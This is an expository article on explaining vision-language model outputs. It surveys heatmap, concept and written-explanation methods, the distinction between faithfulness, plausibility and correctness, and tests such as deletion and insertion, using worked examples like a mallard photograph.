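# Explaining the outputs of vision-language models: user trust, bias discovery and model improvement

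## What vision-language models do and what it means to explain their outputs

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. It can answer a question about a photograph in words, or score how well each of several captions fits the photograph. People use these models to describe surroundings to blind users, read documents and charts, analyse medical scans and steer robots. The networks contain billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular photograph led to a particular answer. Explaining an output means giving people something they can understand, such as a map laid over the image or a sentence of reasons.

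Researchers often conflate three questions about an explanation of a vision-language model's output: whether it reflects how the model produced that output, whether it describes the image accurately, and whether it helps the reader. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

### Two families of model

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector) of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training pulled the vectors of true pairs towards the same direction and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. Only direction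 counts, so the comparison is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With *u* for the vector of image *I* and *v* for the vector of text *T*, the score is

$$s(I,T)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To choose among several candidate texts, the model divides each score by a small number τ, called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities:

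$$p(T_k\mid I)=\frac{\exp\big(s(I,T_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(I,T_j)/\tau\big)}$$

CLIP's temperature can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in probabilities. CLIP's training allows it to multiply scores by up to 100. At that limit, if the caption "a duck" scores 0.27 and "a goose" scores 0.25, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Explaining why the model chose "duck" over "goose" therefore requires accounting for the 0.02 gap, which an explanation of the duck score alone may miss.

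Here, a generative model is one that writes text about an image one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current large models chain together an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi et al., 2026) describes a typical version. The model resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. The projector, a small adapter network, merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one and maps the result into the space that the language model uses for words. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 visual tokens, which enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question.

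LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a simpler projector, a single matrix multiplication. LLaVA is a generative model, but its image encoder is one half of CLIP, a contrastive model.

With *V* for the visual tokens, *X* for the tokens of the question and *y* for those of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid V,X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(y_i\mid V,X,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

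Each factor depends on the image, the question and the words the model has already written, and any of these can determine the next token. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer about an image is based on the image. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much the image contributes in a newer design that drops the image encoder and feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model. On images of documents, the model's prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a unit of surprise) as training went from 1 billion to 40 billion tokens. But replacing the real image with a uniform one never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so most of the improvement came from modelling language. The image mattered far more on charts, where it cut the error by 46%, and production-scale models of this design do pick up the layout of a page.

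### One photograph and three kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown female mallard floating on a pond, with a white plastic buoy next to her and a wooden jetty behind. Someone asks a generative model what bird this is. The model answers "A duck" and gives as its reason "because it has a glossy green head". The answer is right, but the reason is wrong because only male mallards have green heads.

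A heatmap gives each region of the image a number for how much it contributed to the output, and software usually displays the numbers as colours. For the mallard, the map might be bright over the buoy and dim over the bird. Many methods derive the numbers from gradients or attention inside the network. With a contrastive model, each map is specific to one image and one text. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) describes how researchers apply a method called Grad-CAM to CLIP to find the visual features that raise the match with a given text, so "duck" and "jetty" can yield different maps of the same photograph. Generative models are more complicated to explain because each token has its own probability. *GLIMPSE* (2025) points out that established methods typically explain one label or one token, while current models write several sentences.

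A heatmap also shows which region of the image is relevant, but not how the network processed it. The network could have processed the buoy under the bright patch as a buoy, a swan or a pale blob.

A written explanation consists of reasons in ordinary language that a model gives for its answer. It can come before the answer or after it, and He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, keep the two orders apart in their notation. If *I* is the image, *Q* the question, *a* the answer and *E* the explanation, the rules of probability give

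$$\text{explanation first:}\quad p(E\mid I,Q)\;p(a\mid I,Q,E)$$

$$\text{answer first:}\quad p(a\mid I,Q)\;p(E\mid I,Q,a)$$

In the first line, the answer depends partly on *E*. Here *E* is a chain of thought, which can influence the answer but does not have to. In the second line, the model generates the explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer and can at best describe what did. A contrastive model cannot give either kind of explanation, because it outputs a score, not text.

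A concept is a direction or component inside a model that corresponds to something people can name, such as "water". For the mallard, a concept explanation might list "water" and "swan" as strongly active and "feathers" as weakly active. TextSpan, a method that Bilgiç et al. mention, breaks a model's representation of an image into parts that carry text labels. Concepts name what the model detected, which heatmaps do not, but *ConEx* (2026) observes that few concept methods locate their concepts in the picture. *ConEx* tries to do both by multiplying a measure of the concept's presence by a map of relevance.

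### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examines advice about chest X-rays that comes with explanations. It separates both properties from explanation correctness, the degree to which an explanation's statements are true of the image, which three radiologists rated from 1 to 7.

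The mallard example can distinguish all three. Suppose experimenters find out why the model answered "A duck". When they paint out the white buoy, the answer changes to "A goose". They also find that the buoy had activated the concept "swan" inside the network, and that swans often appeared on the water with ducks in the training photographs. We can now compare three reasons the model might have given for its answer.

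The explanation "Because there is a swan beside it" is faithful, since the model's answer depended on the supposed swan. But it is false about the image, where the supposed swan is a piece of plastic, and it would persuade few people, because swans also share ponds with geese.

The explanation "because it has a glossy green head" is plausible, at least to a reader who cannot see the photograph. However, the photograph shows no green head, and this feature did not influence the model's answer.

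The explanation "because there is a jetty behind it" correctly describes the image, but the jetty had no effect on the output, and nobody would accept it as a reason to call a bird a duck.

Kayser and colleagues point out that a correct medical suggestion can come with an explanation full of errors, and an incorrect one with an explanation that is largely accurate. An example from He and colleagues shows a wrong answer with a persuasive reason. Asked what period of the day a photograph showed, a model answered "Noon" when the right choice was "afternoon". Its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun was at its peak. The detail about the shadows was false, and the explanation left out the time on the clock, the one fact that would have settled the question.

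In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave question-answering models greyscale versions of colour photographs. Asked about the season in one of them, a model answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". A person looking at the colour original could mistake the green trees for something the model had observed. But the model received no colour, so the greenness of the trees cannot have led to its answer, and the explanation is verifiably unfaithful.

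Readers normally have no such inside knowledge, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A test has to intervene instead, as the experimenters did with the buoy. A heatmap marks certain regions as important to the output, so erasing those regions should change the output if they did matter.

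Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, it may not reflect how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the nicer-looking explanations and would perform better, although the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system works. Usefulness to users therefore has to be measured separately.

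Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation always loses something by simplifying. There is no settled way to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

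### When one model explains another

In the mallard example, the model explains its own answer. In many systems a second model writes the explanation, which weakens the case that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from examples of written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. It is trained to imitate the reasons people give, which favours plausible explanations, but nothing ties what it writes to the other model's computation.

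*NLX-GPT* (2022) raises this objection against earlier systems and proposes a single model that writes the answer and the explanation together, in one sentence of the form "the answer is … because …". This removes the gap between two networks but does not ensure that the explanation is faithful, since the remark about green trees in a greyscale photograph came from NLX-GPT.

The X-ray system of Kayser and colleagues is an intermediate case. An image network first predicts a finding such as pneumonia, and a text decoder then writes an explanation from that label and the image features the network used. Because the decoder is given the label, it would justify a wrong one just as it would a right one. For contrastive models, written explanations always have to come from another model.

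### Spurious correlations and hallucinations

The buoy on the pond illustrates two faults that explanations might help people catch. A spurious correlation is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it, as swans went with ducks. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fire hydrants, which mostly stand on streets. Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual settings such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant in the image, the model was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random image.

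A hallucination is a statement by the model about something that is not in the image, such as an absent hydrant. Early research dealt mostly with absent objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, note that the term now also covers false attributes, such as a green head ascribed to a brown duck, and false relations between objects.

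Spurious correlations are one source of hallucinations. Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, a model released in 2026, on everyday photographs that lacked a particular object. The model reported the object in 6.8% of photographs with a strong misleading cue and 0.3% of those without it. The model's own earlier words may be another source. Chen and colleagues found that an object's position in a caption is alone a good predictor of whether the model invented it, with later mentions more likely to be invented. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, position alone averaged 79.7 across six models, compared with 81.3 for the best method that uses signals inside the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that models infer further objects from those already in the caption, which the product formula permits.

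In the mallard example, "swan" and "green head" are both hallucinations, but only one reveals the model's actual mistake. Checking an explanation against the photograph would flag both without showing which one reveals the mistake.

### Who wants an explanation

One audience is the user who has to accept or reject a single answer. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) argues that people need to be told when to trust these models because their use is spreading rapidly. In the work by He and colleagues, the intended users are blind and low-vision people, who cannot compare the answer with the picture. The doctors and medical students in the study by Kayser and colleagues could see the X-ray, but most needed help reading it. Such users want to know whether the answer is right, and how the network computed it interests them mainly as a clue.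 A false detail in the explanation can help them if they are able to notice it and harm them if they are not.

Researchers and developers want to understand the model rather than a single answer, so they look for patterns across many outputs, which they might then report or try to remove. They need faithful explanations, because a convincing but false one about green heads would lead them to fix the wrong thing. They can tolerate some noise in individual explanations as long as the errors do not all lean in the same direction. They cannot find a spurious correlation by looking at one success, because when the model recognises a hydrant on a street, the answer is correct whether or not it relied on the street. So for each object and each suspected cue, Hosseini and colleagues ranked photographs by how strongly the cue appeared and compared the model's answers at the two ends of the ranking.

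## Heatmaps that show which parts of an image an answer depends on

In the mallard example, experimenters showed that the buoy mattered by painting it out, but they had to suspect it first. A heatmap should highlight the buoy even if nobody suspects it. Methods based on gradients or attention need relatively little computation. Others hide parts of the image and record how the answer changes, which takes far more computation. Researchers also use hiding to check the gradient and attention methods.

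### Grad-CAM on a contrastive model

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for networks that sort images into fixed classes. A contrastive model has no fixed classes, so the method starts from the score for one text. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) sets out the steps for CLIP. The image passes through the encoder, and a chosen layer yields activations *A*, with one value for each position (*i*, *j*) and each channel *c*. A channel is a feature that the layer computes at every position. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the score *s*, which is how much the score would change if an activation changed slightly. Averaging the gradient over all *N* positions gives each channel a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

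$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{c}_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c A^{c}_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose three channels respond to white blobs, feathers and wood, and their weights for the text "a duck" are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The activations over the buoy are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the map value there is 0.46. The activations over the bird are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which gives 0.18. Only the wood channel is active over the jetty, at 0.7, so the sum is −0.21, which becomes 0. The map is brightest on the buoy. The jetty lowered the score, but it looks the same on the map as a region that had no effect.

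The backward pass can start from the similarity score or from the probability of a caption, and the two starting points answer different questions. If "a duck" and "a goose" are the only candidates, then

$$\nabla p_{\text{duck}}=\frac{p_{\text{duck}}\,(1-p_{\text{duck}})}{\tau}\,\big(\nabla s_{\text{duck}}-\nabla s_{\text{goose}}\big)$$

A heatmap computed from an answer's probability shows which parts of the image separate "duck" from "goose", while one computed from the answer's score can also highlight water that raises both scores equally.

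CLIP's usual image encoder is a transformer, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, explain why Grad-CAM works poorly there. The encoder adds one extra token to the patches, the class token, and only the class token's final vector enters the score. The patches in the last layer receive no gradient at all. Users have to fall back on the layer before, and the resulting maps light up points that have nothing to do with the text. Grad-ECLIP looks instead at the attention step, where the class token collects information from the patches. If patch *i* passes on the vector *v<sub>i</sub>*, its map value is

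$$M_i=\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{i,c}$$

Here the channel weights *w<sub>c</sub>* come from the gradient, and λ<sub>i</sub> is a loosened version of the attention weight, used because CLIP's actual attention weights are close to zero for most patches.

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found that heatmaps for CLIP often highlight the background instead of the named object. This happened with different types of image encoder and different heatmap methods. Either the model relies on the background or the heatmap method misrepresents what the model relies on, and nobody can tell which from the map alone.

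### Why attention need not show the cause

In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. If *q<sub>t</sub>* is the query vector of token *t* and *k<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* are the key and value vectors of token *i*, all of them computed by the network, then

$$a_{ti}=\frac{\exp\big(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d\,\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\,\big)},\qquad \text{collected information}=\sum_i a_{ti}\,v_i$$

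where *d* is the length of the vectors. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. A raw attention map averages the weights between an answer token and each visual token over all heads and layers. It costs almost nothing, because the model computes the weights anyway.

In the upper layers, the vector at a patch's position also contains information from other patches. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) accounts for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. With *A<sub>l</sub>* for the matrix of layer *l*, averaged over heads, and *I* for the identity matrix, which stands for what each token carries forward unchanged,

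$$R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)$$

Neither formula contains the output, so for the same photograph and preceding words, each method gives the same map whether the next word is "duck" or "goose".

An attention weight also measures only how much the model scales a value vector before adding it to the others. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less to the sum than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2, and later layers may not use either contribution.

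Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, measured how far attention falls short. They divided each image into between 16 and 128 regions that roughly followed objects. Then they blocked the model's access to some of them by forcing the attention weights on those regions to zero in every layer. The effect of region *k* on a token *y<sub>t</sub>* that the model had already written is the drop in its log-probability:

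$$\Delta_k(t)=\log p\,(y_t\mid \text{whole image})-\log p\,(y_t\mid \text{region } k \text{ blocked})$$

Kang and colleagues scored how well each method predicted the measured effects in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. Random numbers averaged 0.31 and raw attention 0.40. Plain gradients with respect to the pixels reached 0.64, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, reached 0.71.

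The attention weights did contain the missing information, but treating all heads alike had hidden it. Kang and colleagues trained a small estimator that gives each head its own weight, or 1,152 weights for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. After training on 2,000 examples, it scored 0.72 and took 0.024 seconds for ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP. The estimator had an advantage over the other methods because it was trained to predict the same blocking effect that the test measures.

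### Combining attention with gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the older idea behind AttnLRP, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, so that the total stays the same. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf proposed a simpler scheme in 2021, and many later methods build on it. In each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, discard negative products and average over the heads. Relevance then accumulates from layer to layer:

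$$\bar A_l=\operatorname{mean}_h\,\max\big(0,\ \nabla A_l^h\odot A_l^h\big),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A_l R$$

*R* starts as the identity matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each attention weight, which the weights alone don't show. If a head attends to the jetty but "duck" would be just as likely without that attention, the product is close to zero. The map also changes with the word it explains.

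For contrastive models, however, it may change very little. Bilgiç et al. gave models images together with the name of something absent, such as a photograph of a dog with the text "cat", and standard methods highlighted the dog. They trace this to the geometry of the text vectors. Most heatmap methods are at least roughly linear in the text vector. The vector for "cat" consists of a part that points in the direction of "dog" and a remainder *r*, so the map splits in the same way:

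$$M_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\; M_{\text{dog}}+M_{r}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two text vectors. If the cosine is 0.6, six tenths of the dog map reappears in the cat map. Across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard image collection, the cosine averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. Bilgiç et al. then compared maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 photographs. With Chefer's method on CLIP, the overlap was 48.7% when the text named an object in the picture and 44.9% when it named something absent. Grad-CAM separated the two cases better, with overlaps of 44.7% and 33.8%.

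The remedy removes from the text vector whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, then computes the map. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw the corrected maps were better at telling which class a map belonged to. But CLIP computes its score with the whole text vector. If the dog's fur and four legs raise the score for "cat", then a map that highlights the dog is faithful, and the corrected map explains a different query from the one the model was given. Neither map can show that the model is responding to fur and legs rather than to a cat.

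### The deletion and insertion tests

Like painting out the buoy, the usual tests of a heatmap's faithfulness change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. The deletion test removes regions in order of their brightness on the heatmap, starting with the brightest, and records the probability of the original output after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is good.

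Suppose the mallard photograph consists of four equal regions: bird, buoy, jetty and water. Map A ranks the buoy first and the bird second, and map B swaps them. Removing regions in each map's order gives the following invented probabilities of "duck".

| Share of the image removed | Map A (buoy first) | Map B (bird first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
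| 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area is the sum of the values, with the first and last counted at half, multiplied by the step of 0.25. This gives 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.25 for map A and 0.35 for map B. For insertion, if the buoy alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the bird alone raises it to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.90, the areas are 0.675 for map A and 0.625 for map B. Map A scores better on both tests, as it should, because the model relied mainly on the buoy.

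Many papers also compare heatmaps with object masks, which are outlines that people or software have drawn around the objects. A common measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the highlighted region and the mask divided by the total area they cover. If we keep only the brightest region of each map, map B scores 1 against the outline of the duck and map A scores 0. This reverses the earlier ranking, because the mask shows where a sensible observer would look and contains no information about the model. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore classify overlap with masks as a measure of plausibility and use deletion and insertion to measure faithfulness.

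AttnLRP's results differ in the same way between two studies. In the test by Kang and colleagues, it predicted the effects of blocking image regions far better than raw attention did. In a comparison of fourteen methods by Liang and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, its maps overlapped with the named objects by only 9.9%, barely more than raw attention's 8.2%.

Deleting part of an image leaves a hole, and images with holes are unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "duck" falls after a grey square replaces the buoy, the cause may be the loss of the buoy, or the model may have interpreted the square as a rock. To limit this problem, some researchers fill the hole with a blur or an average colour. Liang and colleagues report results for the first 10% to 30% of the image removed, before large holes dominate. Kang and colleagues block attention to a region instead,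 which leaves the pixels intact, but the image encoder has already mixed information between patches by then, so neighbouring patches still contain some information from the blocked region. Removing regions at random gives a useful baseline, since random holes are unnatural too.

Both tests also use only the order in which a map ranks the regions. A map that gives the buoy 0.51 and the bird 0.49 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, although a little noise could reverse the first order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) suggests that this effect may be present in tests on text, where its own method spread importance over many words and did worse on insertion.

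Comparing maps from different models takes more care than comparing maps from one model. Agarwal (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, searched for the smallest area that, when blurred, would most reduce CLIP's score for a class. When CLIP classified cars by matching images to captions, the deletion score was 18.5% better than when it used an extra layer trained on the car classes. Agarwal concludes that explanations of the caption-matching version are more faithful. But the area is also smaller for a classifier that starts out less certain, or whose score falls more easily when pixels are missing, even if its maps are no better.

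### One map for every word

With a generative model, each token has its own heatmap. If a model mistakes a buoy for a duck and writes "a duck on a pond", the map for "duck" might highlight the buoy and the map for "pond" the water. The map for "on" may mean very little, because after "a duck" the model can predict "on" mostly from grammar. A single map for the whole sentence has to combine these maps, and a plain average gives "on" and "duck" equal weight.

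Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, filter out the words that depend on language. For each token, they compute the gradient of its score with respect to the attention weights in every layer. They then compare the largest gradient on any visual token, *S*<sub>img</sub>, with the largest on any text token, *S*<sub>text</sub>. If *M<sub>t</sub>* is the map for token *t*, the map for the sentence is

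$$M=\sum_t \delta_t M_t,\qquad \delta_t=\max\big(0,\ S_{\text{img}}^{t}-S_{\text{text}}^{t}\big)$$

The method drops tokens that were more sensitive to the text than to the image, and it filters individual heads by the same comparison. To check the filters, Bousselham and colleagues built sentences on the pattern "I see a … as well as a …", so they knew in advance which words were filler. The ratio of weight on content words to weight on filler was 9 without filters, 89 with only the token filter, and 96 with both.

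The deletion test replaced up to 90% of the pixels with an average colour and measured perplexity, which rises as the model finds the correct answer more surprising. Each method's score is the area under the curve of perplexity divided by its value for the intact image, so here a higher score is better. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.1 and the best rival 13.5. On 1,000 questions about images with LLaVA-1.5, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93, close to the 0.9 they would have scored if the deletions had made no difference. The test hardly separates good maps from bad ones for these questions, perhaps because LLaVA can guess many of the short answers from the question. It also measures the perplexity of the reference answer, which may differ from the answer the model gave.

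*GLIMPSE* builds on Chefer's scheme but gives more weight to influential heads and to deeper layers. When it combines the maps, the weight of each token is the model's confidence in it, *p<sub>t</sub>*, times its relevance to the question, *a<sub>t</sub>*, rescaled so that the weights add up to one:

$$M=\sum_t\beta_t M_t,\qquad \beta_t=\frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

The test used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and a dataset of maps showing which image regions people looked at to answer questions. The rank correlation with these human maps was 0.25 for GLIMPSE and 0.02 for raw attention. Chefer's original method, which accumulates noise in such a deep network, scored −0.15, but limiting it to the last twelve layers raised its score to 0.17. In the deletion test over the first 30% of the image, GLIMPSE scored 0.617, the twelve-layer version of Chefer's method 0.719, raw attention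 0.723, Grad-CAM 0.782 and attention rollout 0.901.

The human maps scored 0.589 on the deletion test, better than every automatic method, and also scored best on the insertion test. The people who made them knew nothing about the model, so a good deletion score doesn't prove that a method has extracted any information from the network. A map can score well by marking the part of the image that answers the question, as long as the model uses that part too.

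These results also show how much the methods disagree. An earlier study compared the same human maps with a different method, found a rank correlation of −0.20 and concluded that models look at different regions from people. *GLIMPSE* disputes this, citing its own correlation of +0.25. The two studies also used different models and possibly different questions, which could contribute to the gap. But even when *GLIMPSE* compared methods on the same model and questions, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to +0.25. The ranking of methods also varies between tests. Raw attention did little better than random numbers in the test by Kang and colleagues, but in the ImageNet test with LLaVA-1.5 it came second with 2.17, close behind DEX-AR with 2.31.

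*GLIMPSE* analyses an error that shows how easily people can read too much into a heatmap. A model was asked which sex uses a restroom and answered that both do, "as it includes urinals and sinks". The correct answer was male. The heatmap was bright over the sinks, and *GLIMPSE* infers that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. But the model named the urinals in its answer, so it may have recognised them and still drawn the wrong conclusion. A map of locations cannot show whether a model failed to recognise an object or reasoned wrongly about it.

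Earlier words cause a further complication, since their influence can leak into the map of a later word. Liang and colleagues study this in maps that come from a technique called the logit lens. It takes the internal vector at each image position, feeds it to the model's output layer as if the next word were due, and reads off the score for, say, "duck". The map for "duck" often shares patterns with the maps for the words before it. Liang and colleagues combine those earlier maps into a context map *C<sub>t</sub>* and subtract as much of it as fits the current map *A<sub>t</sub>*:

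$$M_t=\max\big(0,\ A_t-\beta_t C_t\big),\qquad \beta_t=\frac{\langle A_t,C_t\rangle}{\langle C_t,C_t\rangle}$$

The plausibility score is higher for maps that cover the right object for nouns and stay dark for words like "of". On Qwen2-VL-2B, subtraction raised it from 31.6 to 41.8, and averaging maps from several sizes of the image raised it to 44.5. The best earlier method scored 39.1. Faithfulness improved much less on one of its two tests than on the other. When the model was given only the 30% of the image that the map marked brightest, the gain in log-probability rose from 2.79 to 2.83. When that 30% was deleted instead, the drop rose from 2.18 to 2.40. Subtraction can discard real evidence when two words depend on the same region, as "green" and "head" would. For words that name objects, it removed 83% of the brightness outside the object and 58% of the brightness inside it.

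### Separating image evidence from language priors

Hiding regions can produce the map itself as well as test it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, do this with a method called EAGLE, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into a set *V* of about 64 patches of similar colour and looks for a subset *S* that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen words *y<sub>i</sub>*:

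$$F(S)=\sum_i p\,(y_i\mid S)+\sum_i\big(1-p\,(y_i\mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

The first sum is large if the model would write the words when shown only *S*, and the second is large if it would not write them when shown everything except *S*. There are too many subsets to check them all, so EAGLE adds one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises *F* most. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 evaluations. EAGLE took 258 seconds to explain a caption from LLaVA-1.5, while two gradient-based methods took 15 and 36 seconds, but EAGLE used less than half the memory.

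On those captions, EAGLE scored 0.597 for insertion and 0.455 for deletion, while the best rival scores were 0.530 and 0.517. This advantage is unsurprising because EAGLE searches for the order that makes the two parts of *F* large, and those parts are almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure. In a separate check, the brightest point for a word like "cat" lay inside the outline of the cat in 78% of cases for EAGLE and 56% for the best rival, but this again measures plausibility.

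EAGLE also estimates whether a word came from the image or from a language prior, the model's expectation of which words usually follow which. The obvious approach is to compare the word's probability with and without the image. Chen, Guo and colleagues object that the probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears. Suppose "duck" has a probability of 0.60 without the image, and 0.60, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.62 as four regions appear one after another. The comparison gives a difference of 0.02, as if the image hardly mattered. EAGLE instead adds up how far the probability rises above its lowest value along the way:

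$$I=\sum_{r}\Big(p_r-\min_j p_j\Big)$$

For "duck" the sum is 0 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.57. A word like "on", with probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, gets 0.01. However, the formula can miss a word that depends on the image, because its minimum excludes the probability for the empty image. If the first region raised the probability of "duck" from 0.10 to 0.95 and it stayed there, the score would be zero, the same as for a word that didn't depend on the image at all.

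Language priors also help explain why EAGLE's heatmaps improve on rival methods less for questions than for captions. With LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's lead over the best rival in the insertion test was 0.067 for captions but only 0.020 for questions. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to answers that depend largely on reasoning and expectation.

They also used EAGLE to trace hallucinations. When a model wrongly said that an object was present, they computed the map for the answer "no" and removed regions until the model answered correctly. In one photograph, the region that led a model to report a snowboard contained a surfboard. In another, a model missed a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but found it once the head of the fork was removed. The procedure requires someone to know that the answer is wrong and to recognise what the highlighted region contains.

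### Tracing evidence through reasoning

Current models often write a long chain of thought before they answer. Given a photograph, a model might write that a man is wearing a cap with a badge, and then conclude that he is an officer. When it writes "officer", it can draw on the words "cap" and "badge" in its own text, and may hardly use the image. A heatmap of the answer's direct dependence on the image would then be almost dark, even though the cap in the photograph led to the answer.

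Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow the indirect routes with a method called VTRACE. It first estimates the direct contribution *W<sub>ij</sub>* of each token *i* to each later token *j*, from how closely the information that *i* supplies through attention matches the change in *j*. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, multiplying again gives those that pass through two, and so on. VTRACE adds all of them up, with a factor γ that sets how much longer routes count:

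$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

Tokens influence only later tokens, so every route ends and the series is finite. Suppose the patch with the cap contributes 0.05 directly to "officer", 0.4 to "wearing" and 0.5 to "badge". If "wearing" contributes 0.5 to "officer" and "badge" contributes 0.4, the total with γ = 1 is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, nine times the direct contribution. In a real example from Yuan and colleagues, the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by the single strongest route and second with all routes included.

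Another problem arises when image patches and words compete in one ranking. Two earlier methods put punctuation and the letters of multiple-choice options among their top ten tokens and left out every image patch, even though the question was how many dogs the picture showed. VTRACE corrects the balance by masking all image tokens, all the user's words, or both, and measuring how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If *D* stands for these drops, the image's share of the credit is

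$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\big(D_{\text{image}}+D_{\text{both}}-D_{\text{text}}\big)$$

and the share of the text follows by swapping the two. With drops of 4 for the image, 6 for the text and 8 for both, the image gets 3 and the text gets 5. VTRACE then rescales the scores of the image patches so that their total stands in this proportion to the total for the words.

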